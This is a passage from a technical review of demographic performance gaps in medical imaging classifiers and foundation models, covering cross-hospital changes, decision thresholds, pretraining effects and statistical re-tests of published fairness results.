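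These two results do not contradict the correlations, because they concern AUC, which would not reveal a shift in a whole group's scores. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) measured the threshold gap directly. On CheXpert, they erased the age, sex and race information that a linear model could recover from two encoders. The underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group fell from 0.167 to 0.054 with one encoder, but only from 0.136 to 0.101 with the other. AUC dropped by 0.01 to 0.02.

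So age information contributes to the age gap in these models, but the evidence for race is weaker. With the first encoder, the gap between Black and white patients fell from 0.095 to 0.044, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. With the second encoder, the gap hardly changed.

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, erased age and sex from six encoders of retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and the AUC for disease fell in all 12 settings, by 0.008 to 0.090. Sharma then repeated the test after pairing each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough pairs, the same sex. The drop in AUC was now below 0.005, the smallest effect the test could detect. The classifiers had therefore relied on age and sex because these predicted the diagnosis in the particular dataset used.

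Sharma calls a model's use of age to predict disease a shortcut, because it makes a healthy older patient more likely to get a positive result. But if the disease is more common in old age, using age also improves the estimate of risk. In the PAPILA dataset, the link between age and disease is partly an artefact, because the healthy volunteers were younger than the patients. A model that learned this link would overstate the difference in risk between older and younger people at a clinic where healthy and diseased patients are closer in age.

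### What happened at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues tested the MIMIC-CXR models on the other five collections combined. In every combination of task and attribute, models with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR also had a higher AUC on the other collections. The gaps were much less predictable. Among 16 combinations, the correlation between the gap on MIMIC-CXR and the gap on the other collections was negative in five and positive but below 0.5 in three. It ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

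MEDFAIR's external tests ranked training methods, whereas these correlations show whether the model with the smallest gap in Boston is also a good choice elsewhere. In about half the combinations, it may not be. A correlation doesn't show whether the gap stays the same size. If three models had internal gaps of 10, 20 and 30 points and external gaps of 1, 2 and 3, the correlation would be perfect even though each gap had shrunk by 90%.

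One example does give the sizes. An ERM model trained on CheXpert to predict "No Finding" had practically the same false positive rate for women and men at Stanford. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women. To see where this came from, Yang and colleagues split the external gap into three parts. With $L_g$ for the error rate in group $g$,

$$L_1^{\text{ext}} - L_2^{\text{ext}} = \big(L_1^{\text{int}} - L_2^{\text{int}}\big) + \big(L_1^{\text{ext}} - L_1^{\text{int}}\big) - \big(L_2^{\text{ext}} - L_2^{\text{int}}\big)$$

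The first part is the gap at the original hospital, and the other two are the changes in each group's rate when the model moves to the new one. The false positive rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so nearly all of the new gap came from the move, and an audit at Stanford could not have found that part.

### How the gap can change when the model does not

In the earlier example, the model gives everyone in subgroup B a score 0.5 higher than a comparable patient in subgroup A, and the decision threshold is 1.0. A second hospital could have the same kinds of patients but an X-ray machine that produces images that lower every score by 1.0.

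| | First hospital: A | First hospital: B | Gap | Second hospital: A | Second hospital: B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The machine affects both groups equally, and the AUC remains 0.86 in each. But the gap in false positive rate shrinks by more than two thirds, and the gap in sensitivity grows. An auditor who looked only at false positives would think the second hospital had less of a problem, even though the model now misses half of the diseased patients in group B and more than two thirds of those in group A.

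A model can also show a gap at a second hospital when it had none at the first. Suppose it detects 95% of large effusions and 55% of small ones, in women and men alike. At the first hospital, 60% of effusions are large in both sexes, so sensitivity is 79% for everyone. At the second, only 30% of women's effusions are large, perhaps because women there have X-rays earlier in the illness, while the share for men is still 60%. Sensitivity falls to 67% for women and stays at 79% for men.

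A change in prevalence alone has no such effect at a fixed threshold, because neither sensitivity nor the false positive rate depends on the mix of healthy and diseased patients. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* proves a version of this for models whose internal representations match across groups once disease status is taken into account. But prevalence does matter if the second hospital chooses a new threshold, because the threshold with the best F1 score depends on how common the finding is. Moving the threshold has the same effect as the machine in the table. "No Finding" is four times as common in MIMIC-CXR as in CheXpert, so the best thresholds could differ widely. Yang and colleagues do not state whether they set new thresholds for the external tests, which makes it harder to tell what caused the changes they found.

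### Choosing a model for a hospital that has not been tested

A developer usually has no data from the hospitals that will later use the model. Yang and colleagues therefore compared eight rules for choosing a model from internal results alone. They considered only models with an overall AUC close to that of the best ERM model. For each rule, they measured how much larger the chosen model's external gap was than the smallest external gap among those models.

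Choosing the model that encoded the least information about the sensitive attribute led to smaller external gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest internal gap. Among training methods, domain-adversarial training (DANN) gave the best result. In DANN, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal representation, and the first is trained to prevent this. This agrees with what Jones and Glocker found for data in which groups are easy to tell apart, as they are in chest X-rays.

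The p values make the evidence for these rules look stronger than it is. The p value for DANN against ERM is about $10^{-117}$, but the comparison covers only 42 settings. A rank test on two sets of 42 values could not give a p value below about $10^{-24}$, even if every result for one method were better than every result for the other. The published values must therefore come from comparing the 1,000 bootstrap averages of each method. Drawing more bootstrap samples would make these p values smaller without adding data from any more hospitals.

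The 42 settings also overlap, since CheXpert supplies 16 of them, including all eight that involve race. Some of the others contain very few cases. VinDr has only about 44 images with pneumothorax. Two of these would come from patients over 80 if the condition were equally common at all ages, so a gap between age groups there is mostly noise.

### What smaller gaps cost

At the training hospital, DANN and group distributionally robust optimisation closed the gap between age groups in the rate of missed enlarged hearts, with little loss of AUC. This result looks more favourable than MEDFAIR's finding that no method clearly beat ERM, but MEDFAIR compared AUCs. A method can narrow a gap in missed cases at a fixed threshold by shifting one group's scores, without improving that group's AUC.

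For "No Finding", models with smaller gaps in false positive rate had larger gaps in expected calibration error. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. Fairer models also had lower F1 scores and average precision, for both "No Finding" and effusion. The calibration result reflects the conflict between accurate risk estimates and equal error rates when prevalence differs between groups.

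An experiment in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* shows how large the drawback can be. The researchers made the prevalence of two findings in CheXpert differ between the sexes by removing half of the women's positive images for each, then compared ERM with a method that removes information about sex.

| | Fluid in the lungs: ERM | Fluid in the lungs: sex removed | Enlarged heart: ERM | Enlarged heart: sex removed |
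|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Equalised odds gap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Difference in average risk error | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The last row compares how far the average risk estimate is from the actual frequency of disease in each sex. Removing information about sex halved or nearly halved the gap in error rates, but the average risk estimate was then off by 7 to 10 percentage points more for one sex than the other. A hospital that only sorts patients into positive and negative might accept this, but one that shows doctors the estimated risk probably should not.

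### Comparisons since 2025

Later studies suggest that some gaps persist from one hospital to another while others change a good deal. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), the AUC gap between subgroups defined by sex and age was 0.110 on the internal test, MIMIC-CXR, and 0.114 on an external one, CheXpert. Pretraining the model on artificial X-rays barely changed the internal gap (0.104) but reduced the CheXpert gap to 0.085, so the internal test alone would have shown almost no benefit. Across all the external tests, gaps shrank by 16% on average.

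The race gap in false positive rate seems less stable in size. When Lotfinia and colleagues tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals, the gap was significant in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap was 12 extra false positives per 100 images without the finding at the first hospital and 6 at the second. No model had a significant race gap in AUC at either hospital.

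Askari and Golnari found different age patterns in classifiers trained and tested separately on two collections. On CheXpert, the classifiers missed disease clearly more often in patients under 40 than in the largest age group. On ChestX-ray14, the gaps were smaller, and patients aged 60 to 80 had underdiagnosis rates 6 to 10 points lower than those aged 40 to 60. Askari and Golnari therefore did not pool the results. Part of the difference may come from the labels, since "No Finding" covers a different list of diseases in ChestX-ray14 than in CheXpert.

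Whether a gap appears can depend more on which patients a model is tested on than on which hospital supplied the training data. The race gap for "No Finding" in MIMIC-CXR and the pneumothorax gap in ChestX-ray14 both appeared whichever collection the model was trained on. A hospital can therefore learn more from testing a model on its own patients than from the developer's internal audit. Few public data exist to check this more widely for race. Of the six chest X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record patients' race.

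## Classifiers built on large pretrained models

The models in the earlier sections learned to recognise disease mainly from labelled medical images. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large image encoder that others have pretrained on at least hundreds of thousands of images, usually without diagnostic labels. The encoder turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers $v(x)$, and a small labelled dataset may then be enough to train a classifier on these numbers.

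An encoder can learn without diagnosis labels in several ways. In masked pretraining, it learns to fill in hidden parts of images. In contrastive pretraining, it learns to produce similar numbers for two altered copies of one image, or for an X-ray and the radiologist's report on it, and different numbers for unrelated pairs.

### Linear probing, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

In linear probing, the developer leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on its output. In fine-tuning, training changes the encoder as well. With $\theta$ for the encoder's parameters, $\theta_0$ for their pretrained values and $\sigma$ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the two objectives are

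$$\text{linear probing: } \min_{w,b}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(\sigma(w\cdot v_{\theta_0}(x_i)+b),\,y_i\big)$$

$$\text{fine-tuning: } \min_{w,b,\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(\sigma(w\cdot v_{\theta}(x_i)+b),\,y_i\big)$$

Linear probing and fine-tuning are both ERM on the diagnosis task, but a linear probe can only use information the encoder has kept. If the encoder discards a detail that matters mainly in one subgroup, no choice of probe weights $w$ can recover it, whereas fine-tuning might. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small number of added parameters.

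Zero-shot use requires a vision-language model, which has a second encoder for text. The developer compares the image with two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". If $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the image's similarities to them, the score is

$$f(x)=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_0}}$$

This is not ERM on the diagnosis task, because nobody fits the model to diagnosis labels. Pretraining still minimises an average loss over image-report pairs, so common kinds of patient carry more weight there too. The developer also needs some labelled images to choose a decision threshold.

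Zero-shot scores can lie very close together. For example, similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 give a score of 0.51. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six vision-language models, three of which gave nearly every image a score around 0.5. Two of these still ranked patients fairly well, with average AUCs of 0.83 and 0.78. But when scores are this close, a tiny shift in one subgroup's scores can move many of its patients across a shared threshold.

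### Pretraining on medical or everyday images

In *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?*, Khan, Afzal and colleagues (2023) compared three encoders pretrained on everyday photographs with three pretrained on medical images. They fine-tuned all six on CheXpert and resampled the test images to balance the subgroups and equalise disease prevalence. Medical pretraining gave higher AUCs but larger gaps between subgroups. The table shows their results for combinations of encoders.

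| Encoders combined | AUC | AUC gap by sex | AUC gap by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 0.804 | 0.008 | 0.029 |
| Medical images | 0.816 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| All six | 0.814 | 0.011 | 0.028 |

Medical pretraining probably improved the AUC for both sexes, even though it widened the gap between them, which Khan and colleagues call a concerning trade-off. If the overall AUC is halfway between the AUCs for the two sexes, the lower one rose from about 0.800 to 0.809, and the higher one rose more.

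The race gaps are also quite noisy. About 7% of the images come from Black patients, or roughly 2,700 of the 38,240 in the test set before resampling. For a finding with 10% prevalence and an AUC of 0.80, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.02 between the three race groups. If Khan and colleagues calculated a gap for each finding and then averaged the gaps, most of the 0.03 gap could be noise. Comparisons between encoders are more precise than the gaps because all the encoders classified the same patients, but a difference of 0.002 means little without confidence intervals.

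To separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned on equal numbers of white, Asian and Black patients. The gaps narrowed relative to a network without pretraining, but pretraining on everyday images still gave smaller gaps in most cases. They concluded that some of the bias comes from pretraining.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, examined an encoder pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. They could not fine-tune the encoder because its developers provided only its outputs, so they trained three classifiers on those outputs and compared them with a DenseNet-121 trained fully on the same CheXpert images. Their main measure was sensitivity minus false positive rate, at a threshold with an overall false positive rate of 20%. For the three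 classifiers, this measure was 7% to 8% lower for women than the average over all subgroups on "No Finding", and 11% to 12% lower for Black patients on effusion. The DenseNet had smaller differences between subgroups and performed better overall.

A moderate shift in one subgroup's scores changes this measure very little. In the earlier example, subgroups A and B both score 0.53, although their error rates differ by 15 points. The larger differences therefore suggest poorer ranking, and the AUCs showed a similar pattern. But the cause may be that the encoder was frozen, rather than how it was pretrained. When Khan and colleagues used fine-tuning instead of linear probing on an encoder with masked pretraining on everyday images, AUC rose from 0.667 to 0.793, and the sex gap fell from 0.026 to 0.009.

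### A benchmark of 20 pretrained models

*FairMedFM* tested 11 encoders on nine classification datasets and nine other models on eight segmentation datasets. It concludes, in nearly the same words as MEDFAIR, that "bias widely exists in FMs [foundation models] for medical imaging tasks". The AUC gap between the sexes averaged more than 5 percentage points.

The smallest datasets raise that average considerably. For COVID-19, the published accuracies and AUCs are consistent with a test set of 24 men and 24 women, with seven of the men and eight of the women in the smaller class. For Alzheimer's disease, they are consistent with a test set of 52 men and 52 women. The table averages the linear-probing results over all 11 encoders. The chance gap for the two chest X-ray collections was calculated assuming that a tenth of the images were used for testing and that the label was "No Finding".

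| Dataset | Test images | Average AUC | Average AUC gap by sex | Average gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-CT-MD | 48 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| ADNI, 1.5 tesla | 104 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CheXpert | About 22,000 | 0.82 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| MIMIC-CXR | About 36,000 | 0.80 | 0.015 | 0.004 |

In the first two datasets, the classifiers hardly did better than guessing, and the gaps were no larger than guessing would produce. Only MIMIC-CXR had a gap clearly above chance, and it was small and in favour of women.

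Most models in the benchmark also performed better on the same sex within a given dataset. In MIMIC-CXR, all 11 linear probes had higher AUCs for women. This agreement makes it less likely that a single encoder causes the gap, but it doesn't show that the gap would appear in new patients, because every model classified the same patients. If the men in a test set happen to have unusually subtle disease, all the models will do worse on men.

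The researchers compared linear probing with LoRA by averaging results over MIMIC-CXR, HAM10000 and FairVLMed10k, a collection of retinal images. LoRA raised the AUC from 0.761 to 0.825 and the sex gap from 0.005 to 0.020. But these gaps are differences between the average AUCs for women and men, so opposite gaps on different datasets cancel out. Linear probes did better for women on MIMIC-CXR and for men on FairVLMed10k. The 0.005 gap is therefore smaller than the typical gap on any of the three datasets, and the comparison does not contradict Khan and colleagues' result for fine-tuning.

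### Gaps in outlining organs and lesions

In segmentation, a model marks the pixels that belong to an organ or lesion. The usual measure is the Dice score, which compares the model's area $\hat Y$ with the area $Y$ an expert marked:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|\hat Y\cap Y|}{|\hat Y|+|Y|}$$

The Dice score is 1 when two areas are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. If an expert marks 1,000 pixels and the model marks 900, with 800 in common, the score is $2 \times 800/(1000 + 900)$, or 0.84. *FairMedFM* averages the scores within each subgroup and takes the difference between the best and worst averages. It also calculates a skew by dividing the worst subgroup's shortfall from 1 by the best subgroup's.

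Dice scores depend on lesion size. If a model's outline of a square lesion is one pixel too small on every side, the score is 0.98 for a lesion 100 pixels wide but 0.78 for one 10 pixels wide. A subgroup whose lesions are smaller, perhaps because doctors find them earlier, will have lower scores even if the model draws every edge equally well. A Dice gap is therefore easier to interpret if researchers also compare lesion sizes.

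The best version of SAM, a general segmentation model trained on everyday images, had a Dice score of 0.845 for women and 0.827 for men on the skin lesions in HAM10000, a gap of 0.017 and a skew of 1.11. Fine-tuning on 80% of the images, which is ERM on the segmentation task, raised the scores to 0.910 and 0.909 and nearly closed the gap. The original gap is probably real, because chance would produce an average gap of about 0.005 with about 2,000 test images if scores varied by 0.15 between images.

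The largest segmentation gaps reached 0.10, but some of the datasets are very small, such as the liver dataset with 20 scans. If ten of those came from each sex and patients' scores had a standard deviation of 0.10, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.036. The task was also easier than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers used the expert's outline to place the points or boxes that mark the target for the model.

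### Encoders pretrained on younger and older patients

In most comparisons, the encoders differ in several ways at once, such as pretraining method, network design and data. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models*, kept the method and the amount of data fixed. They pretrained one encoder on 904,170 retinal photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and another on the same number from a diabetes prevention programme in Shanghai. They did this once with masked pretraining and once with DINOv2.

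| Pretraining data | Average age | Under 40 | 40–70 | Over 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 68.9 | 1.5% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| Shanghai | 47.3 | 27.9% | 68.5% | 3.6% |

Zhou and colleagues then trained classifiers for two diabetic eye diseases on each encoder, by linear probing and by fine-tuning, and compared them on London patients. The encoders performed about equally well overall, but their results differed by age. For diabetic retinopathy with a linear probe, the Shanghai encoder's AUC was 0.073 higher than the London encoder's in patients under 40, similar in the middle age group, and 0.047 lower in patients over 70. Switching from the London encoder to the Shanghai one, with the same labelled training data, therefore shifted the AUC difference between the youngest and oldest groups by 0.12 in favour of the youngest.

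These are differences between two encoders within an age group, not gaps between age groups. Whether the shift narrows the age gap depends on which group the London encoder performed worse on. If it performed worse on older patients, the Shanghai encoder widens the gap.

Sex and ethnicity had no such consistent effect. Although the Shanghai cohort was entirely Chinese, its encoder had an AUC 0.111 higher than the London encoder's for diabetic macular oedema (a swelling of the central retina) in white patients. Zhou and colleagues suggest that age matters more because it changes the retina more. They found that blood vessel complexity differed between age groups even among Asian women alone, but found no significant differences between ethnic groups after similar adjustments.

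The two cohorts also differ in cameras and in how common disease is, so age may not be the only cause. Zhou and colleagues therefore built a third pretraining set from 604,170 London photographs and 300,000 artificial ones that imitated the ages of the younger Shanghai patients. The encoder pretrained on this set did significantly better than the original London encoder on diabetic retinopathy in young patients, both with fine-tuning (p = 0.02) and with linear probing (p = 0.033). This result is the study's best evidence that age itself matters, because most of the images still came from London.

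All these p values come from comparing five training runs on the same test patients, so they understate the uncertainty. The labelled London dataset has 2,000 images, one per person, for both training and testing. If its ages matched the pretraining data, only about 30 people would be under 40, though the researchers may have selected more. A difference of 0.073 would need about 110 young test patients, half of them ill, to be significant, assuming an AUC of 0.85 and moderately correlated errors between the two encoders. Single figures also deserve caution because the difference of 0.111 in white patients fits no pattern in the pretraining data. The direction of the age effect is more convincing than its size, since it appeared for both diseases and several training methods.

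### More complex classifiers on the same encoder

Gupta and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and changed what they trained on top of it. They used Rad-DINO, an encoder for chest X-rays, and trained three classifiers on MIMIC-CXR for eight labels:

- a linear classifier on the encoder's final summary of the image;
- a small network with about 600,000 parameters on the same summary;
- an attention-pooling module with about 38 million parameters, which combines features from four layers of the encoder, chosen in advance, and learns which parts of the image to focus on.

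All three classifiers were trained by ERM with a frozen encoder. AUC rose with classifier complexity for every label. For pneumonia, it rose from 0.791 to 0.812 and then 0.855, and for "No Finding" from 0.812 to 0.824 and then 0.840.

Gupta and colleagues compared subgroups on test images resampled so that each group was the same size and had the same disease prevalence. Performance differences between groups did not shrink consistently as the classifier became more complex. Attention pooling reduced the race differences for lung lesions but consistently increased them for pneumonia. Only the differences between X-ray views tended to shrink, though not for atelectasis.

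Resampling does not increase the number of different patients in a small group. About 4% of the MIMIC-CXR images from Asian, Black and white patients are from Asian patients, which would be roughly 1,300 of the 33,394 test images. At the collection's overall prevalence, about 44 of these would show pneumothorax. With an AUC of 0.94, the 95% confidence interval for Asian patients would extend 0.05 on either side, so a difference of a few percent for a rare finding could easily be noise. The study's own intervals are based on only 100 bootstrap samples, which is few for estimating the ends of an interval.

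The study also measures only AUC, so its results would not show whether a better classifier narrows or widens the race gap in missed disease at a shared threshold.

### Models that learned from radiology reports

CheXzero is a vision-language model pretrained on the images and reports in MIMIC-CXR, without separate diagnosis labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, tested it zero-shot. When predicting "No Finding", CheXzero missed disease more often in women, young patients and Black patients, and the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same pattern in 2021 in networks trained by ERM. The gap can therefore arise without ERM on diagnosis labels, although the reports could pass on the same biases as labels extracted from them.

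The researchers also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images and found that the model's rate of missed disease varied more between patient groups than the radiologists' did. The p values are as low as $10^{-206}$, but they apparently come from comparing bootstrap results, as in the cross-hospital study by Yang and colleagues. If the test images have the same racial mix as the full collection, about 36 come from Black patients, and only those with the disease count towards the miss rate. This sample is too small for a reliable comparison by race.

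A further test covered 48 findings in PadChest, each with more than 100 images. Miss rates differed by more than 5 points between women and men for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 for 45 findings. If a finding has 102 images, half from each sex, and the model misses half of the cases in both, chance produces a gap above 5 points about 60% of the time. Chance would therefore produce about 29 such gaps across 48 such findings, so the count of 31 is weak evidence of a sex gap. The largest sex gap, 24 points for multiple nodules, comes from 102 images. Its published interval runs from 22.5 to 26.0 points, but with so few images it should extend nearly 20 points either side.

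The age result is much stronger. Even for findings this rare, chance would produce a gap above 20 points in only about 30% of cases, assuming the same mix of ages as in the full collection, so chance cannot explain gaps that large in 45 of 48 cases. But differences in prevalence may explain part of the result, as with the earlier age gaps at a shared threshold.

Sourget and colleagues also found, on 8,950 MIMIC-CXR images, that differences in AUC between age groups followed a similar pattern across models, while those by sex and race were generally smaller. Models sometimes performed much better or worse on Asian patients and those aged 18 to 25 than on others, but the confidence intervals were wide because few patients in these groups had each disease.

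Vision-language models can also learn shortcuts. On ChestX-ray14, five of the six models detected pneumothorax better when the patients who had it also had chest drains. In that dataset, drains are more common in men with pneumothorax than in women with it, so the shortcut could produce a sex gap even in a model trained without diagnosis labels.

### Larger models and the size of the gap

Pretraining on more data may shrink gaps. When Khan and colleagues pretrained an encoder on both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert instead of ChestX-ray14 alone, AUC rose from 0.800 to 0.814, the sex gap fell from 0.016 to 0.013, and the race gap fell from 0.031 to 0.028. These reductions are small. The test images also came from CheXpert, so the benefit may come from pretraining on images from the same source rather than from the larger amount of data.

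Other results suggest that the gaps vary between datasets. CheXzero and a fully supervised DenseNet had almost the same AUC for "No Finding" on MIMIC-CXR, 0.85 and 0.84. CheXzero had smaller gaps on that dataset but generally larger ones on the four external datasets. A developer who tested only on MIMIC-CXR would have chosen the model with the larger gaps at other hospitals.

Higher accuracy does not necessarily remove gaps between patient groups either. Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, found that fine-tuning made vision-language models more accurate, but fairness problems remained. Lotfinia and colleagues tested classifiers built on many encoders and found race and gender differences mainly when all groups shared one decision threshold, which a better encoder does not necessarily change.

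A small gap can also accompany poor results for everyone. In *FairLLaVA*, several large models that write chest X-ray reports, including the 4- and 27-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma, had small gaps between patient groups but much lower overall performance than the best models. *Multi Anatomy X-Ray Foundation Model* (2025) compared the performance of encoders across sex and age groups and found some bias in most of them. The general-purpose encoder DINOv2 had no significant gap in any subgroup but had the lowest median score.

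## What the studies share, where they differ and what one benchmark can show

The main studies differ in their images, patients and measures, and also in how well they rule out chance.

| Case | Images | Attributes | Measures | Check against chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021 | Chest X-rays | Age, sex, race, insurance | Underdiagnosis rate | Later re-test: gap of 0.12 by race and sex, 0.04 expected by chance | More missed disease in several groups |
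| Zong and colleagues (MEDFAIR) | Six types | Age, sex, race, skin type | AUC, underdiagnosis rate | None for the gaps | AUC gaps from 0.001 to 0.25 |
| Skin and pathology studies | Skin photographs, tissue slides | Mainly skin type and race | AUC, sensitivity, accuracy | Tests in some studies, later re-tests for others | Clear gaps in sensitivity, uncertain gaps in AUC |
| Experiments on training data | Chest X-rays, brain MRI, skin, mammograms | Mainly sex and age | AUC, sensitivity | Mostly variation between training runs | Labels and shortcuts often matter more than group size |
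| Yang and colleagues | Chest X-rays, skin, retina | Age, sex, race | Error rates at a threshold | Tests, some on bootstrap averages | Gaps often change between hospitals |
| Pretrained encoders, including *FairMedFM* | X-rays, CT, MRI, skin, retina | Age, sex, race | AUC, error rates, Dice score | Intervals in some studies | Gaps vary by dataset, and some are no larger than chance |
| Lotfinia and colleagues, 2026 | Chest X-rays, skin, retina | Age, sex, race, insurance, skin type | AUC, sensitivity, false positive rate | Bootstrap by patient, corrected for many tests | By race, threshold gaps but no significant AUC gap within a hospital |

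Only Lotfinia and colleagues used one procedure for every model and tested whether each gap could be due to chance. For this 2026 re-test, they trained linear probes on 13 public encoders, which gave 133 models: 117 for 13 chest X-ray findings, eight for malignant skin lesions and eight for glaucoma. Each model had one decision threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of the diseased images in the validation data.

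### Age, sex, race and skin type

The table shows how many of the 117 chest X-ray models had a significant gap when groups were compared within a single hospital. "Boston" refers to MIMIC-CXR and "Stanford" to CheXpert.

| Comparison | Significant AUC gap | Significant gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 64 | 116 |
| Race, Boston | 0 | 107 |
| Race, Stanford | 0 | 54 |
| Sex, Boston | 0 | 93 |
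| Sex, Stanford | 0 | 55 |
| Insurance | 59 | 116 |
| Insurance, within age bands | 0 | 18 |

Gaps between age groups are the most consistent. They include the clearest AUC gap in MEDFAIR and the largest gaps in error rates that Yang and colleagues found. In the re-test, the false positive rate differed by age in all eight skin models and all eight retinal models, with median gaps of 0.32 and 0.42 respectively.

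The gaps between insurance groups largely reflect differences in age. Patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the X-rays from people on Medicare, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. But the re-test does not refute the 2021 finding about Medicaid. Within age bands, the median gap in false positive rate was 0.063, and chance alone would produce a gap of 0.054, so the test could detect only large differences. The 2021 study had also left out Medicare patients, which removed much of the age difference.

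Sex gaps in AUC are small and specific to particular findings and hospitals. The only significant gaps in the re-test were in PadChest, where the AUC for an enlarged heart was 0.023 to 0.036 higher in women than in men for seven of the nine encoders tested on chest X-rays.

For race, the pattern is a shift in scores. In Boston, the race group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of 117 models, about twice as many as expected if the two were unrelated. The evidence from Stanford is weaker, at 48 models compared with 39 expected. Pretraining probably does not cause the race gap. The median gap in false positive rate was 0.092 with the public encoders and 0.093 when Lotfinia and colleagues replaced them with one with random parameters. Pretraining on equal numbers from each race category did not reduce the gap either.

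The evidence on skin type is the most limited. The re-test found no significant gap, but only an AUC gap of about 0.07 or more would have been significant.

### Error rates differ more often than rankings

Lotfinia and colleagues also re-tested nine published studies that reported each group's size and results. Only one of 34 AUC gaps between patient groups was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate.

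These counts exaggerate the contrast. Twenty of the 34 AUC gaps come from one study of abdominal CT, which tested ten versions of a model on the same patients. Tests on AUC are also less likely to detect a real gap. In simulated studies where one group's AUC was 0.10 lower, the test typically detected the difference 71% of the time with the Hanley-McNeil variance and 37% of the time with the more cautious bound.

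The re-test helps with the pathology results, where the number of Black patients was the main uncertainty. For the glioma mutation, the smallest racial group had only 15 patients with the mutation and 9 without. Among patients with the mutation, the rate of correct results still differed significantly between groups, by 0.30, compared with a gap of about 0.13 expected by chance. Among those without it, the gap was 0.11, no larger than expected by chance.

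### Why the evidence is less independent than it looks

Every study except those on skin and pathology uses CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR. Few other public collections record race, so nearly all the evidence on race in chest X-rays comes from two American hospitals. In the 2026 re-test, all 552 Hispanic or Latino test patients come from Boston.

Comparisons by age, sex and race also use the same images. An X-ray of a 70-year-old Black woman counts in all three, so if her disease is unusually hard to see, it affects each result. Lotfinia and colleagues caution that their 117 models also share test patients, so those with a significant gap can't be counted as independent replications.

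A standard formula shows how much this matters. If $n$ equally precise estimates have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, their average is only as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth fewer than two.

Some encoders' training data also included test images. The published list of images used to pretrain RAD-DINO includes 114,625 of the 125,992 chest X-rays in the re-test, or 91%, and every test image from CheXpert. The DenseNet-121 in the re-test had been trained on the four collections that supplied these X-rays, with their diagnosis labels. Leaving out both encoders changed little. None of the remaining 91 models had a significant race gap in AUC, but 71 to 89 had one in false positive rate, depending on how finely the researchers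 divided the patients. Gupta and colleagues also tested RAD-DINO on MIMIC-CXR, so their test set probably overlaps with the pretraining images too.

### Choices that can change the verdict

Two studies of the same model can reach different conclusions because of decisions that seem minor, such as how researchers group patients. A RAD-DINO classifier for pneumothorax raised a false alarm on 34 of 100 X-rays from Asian patients and 11 of 100 from Hispanic or Latino patients. MEDFAIR divided patients only into white and non-white, which would hide such a difference.

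Pooling hospitals can create a gap as well as reveal one. In the pneumothorax example, about three quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford and all the Hispanic or Latino patients came from Boston, so some of the gap may be a difference between the hospitals. For AUC, the race gap was significant in 40 of the 117 models in the pooled data, but in none within either hospital:

| Test patients | Median race gap in AUC | Expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
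|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals together | 0.059 | 0.035 | 40 |
| Boston | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 |
| Stanford | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 |

Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that a race gap in pooled data can be a gap between hospitals. That is true in principle, but the Boston result could also be due to smaller groups. The typical gap there was as large as in the pooled data, but the estimates were noisier. An AUC gap in Boston had to reach about 0.08 to be significant, so the re-test does not rule out a moderate race gap in ranking.

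The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. By using a separate threshold for each X-ray view, Lotter reduced the race gap in sensitivity for any finding from 0.077 to 0.042 for a model trained on MIMIC-CXR, and from 0.075 to 0.054 for one trained on CheXpert.

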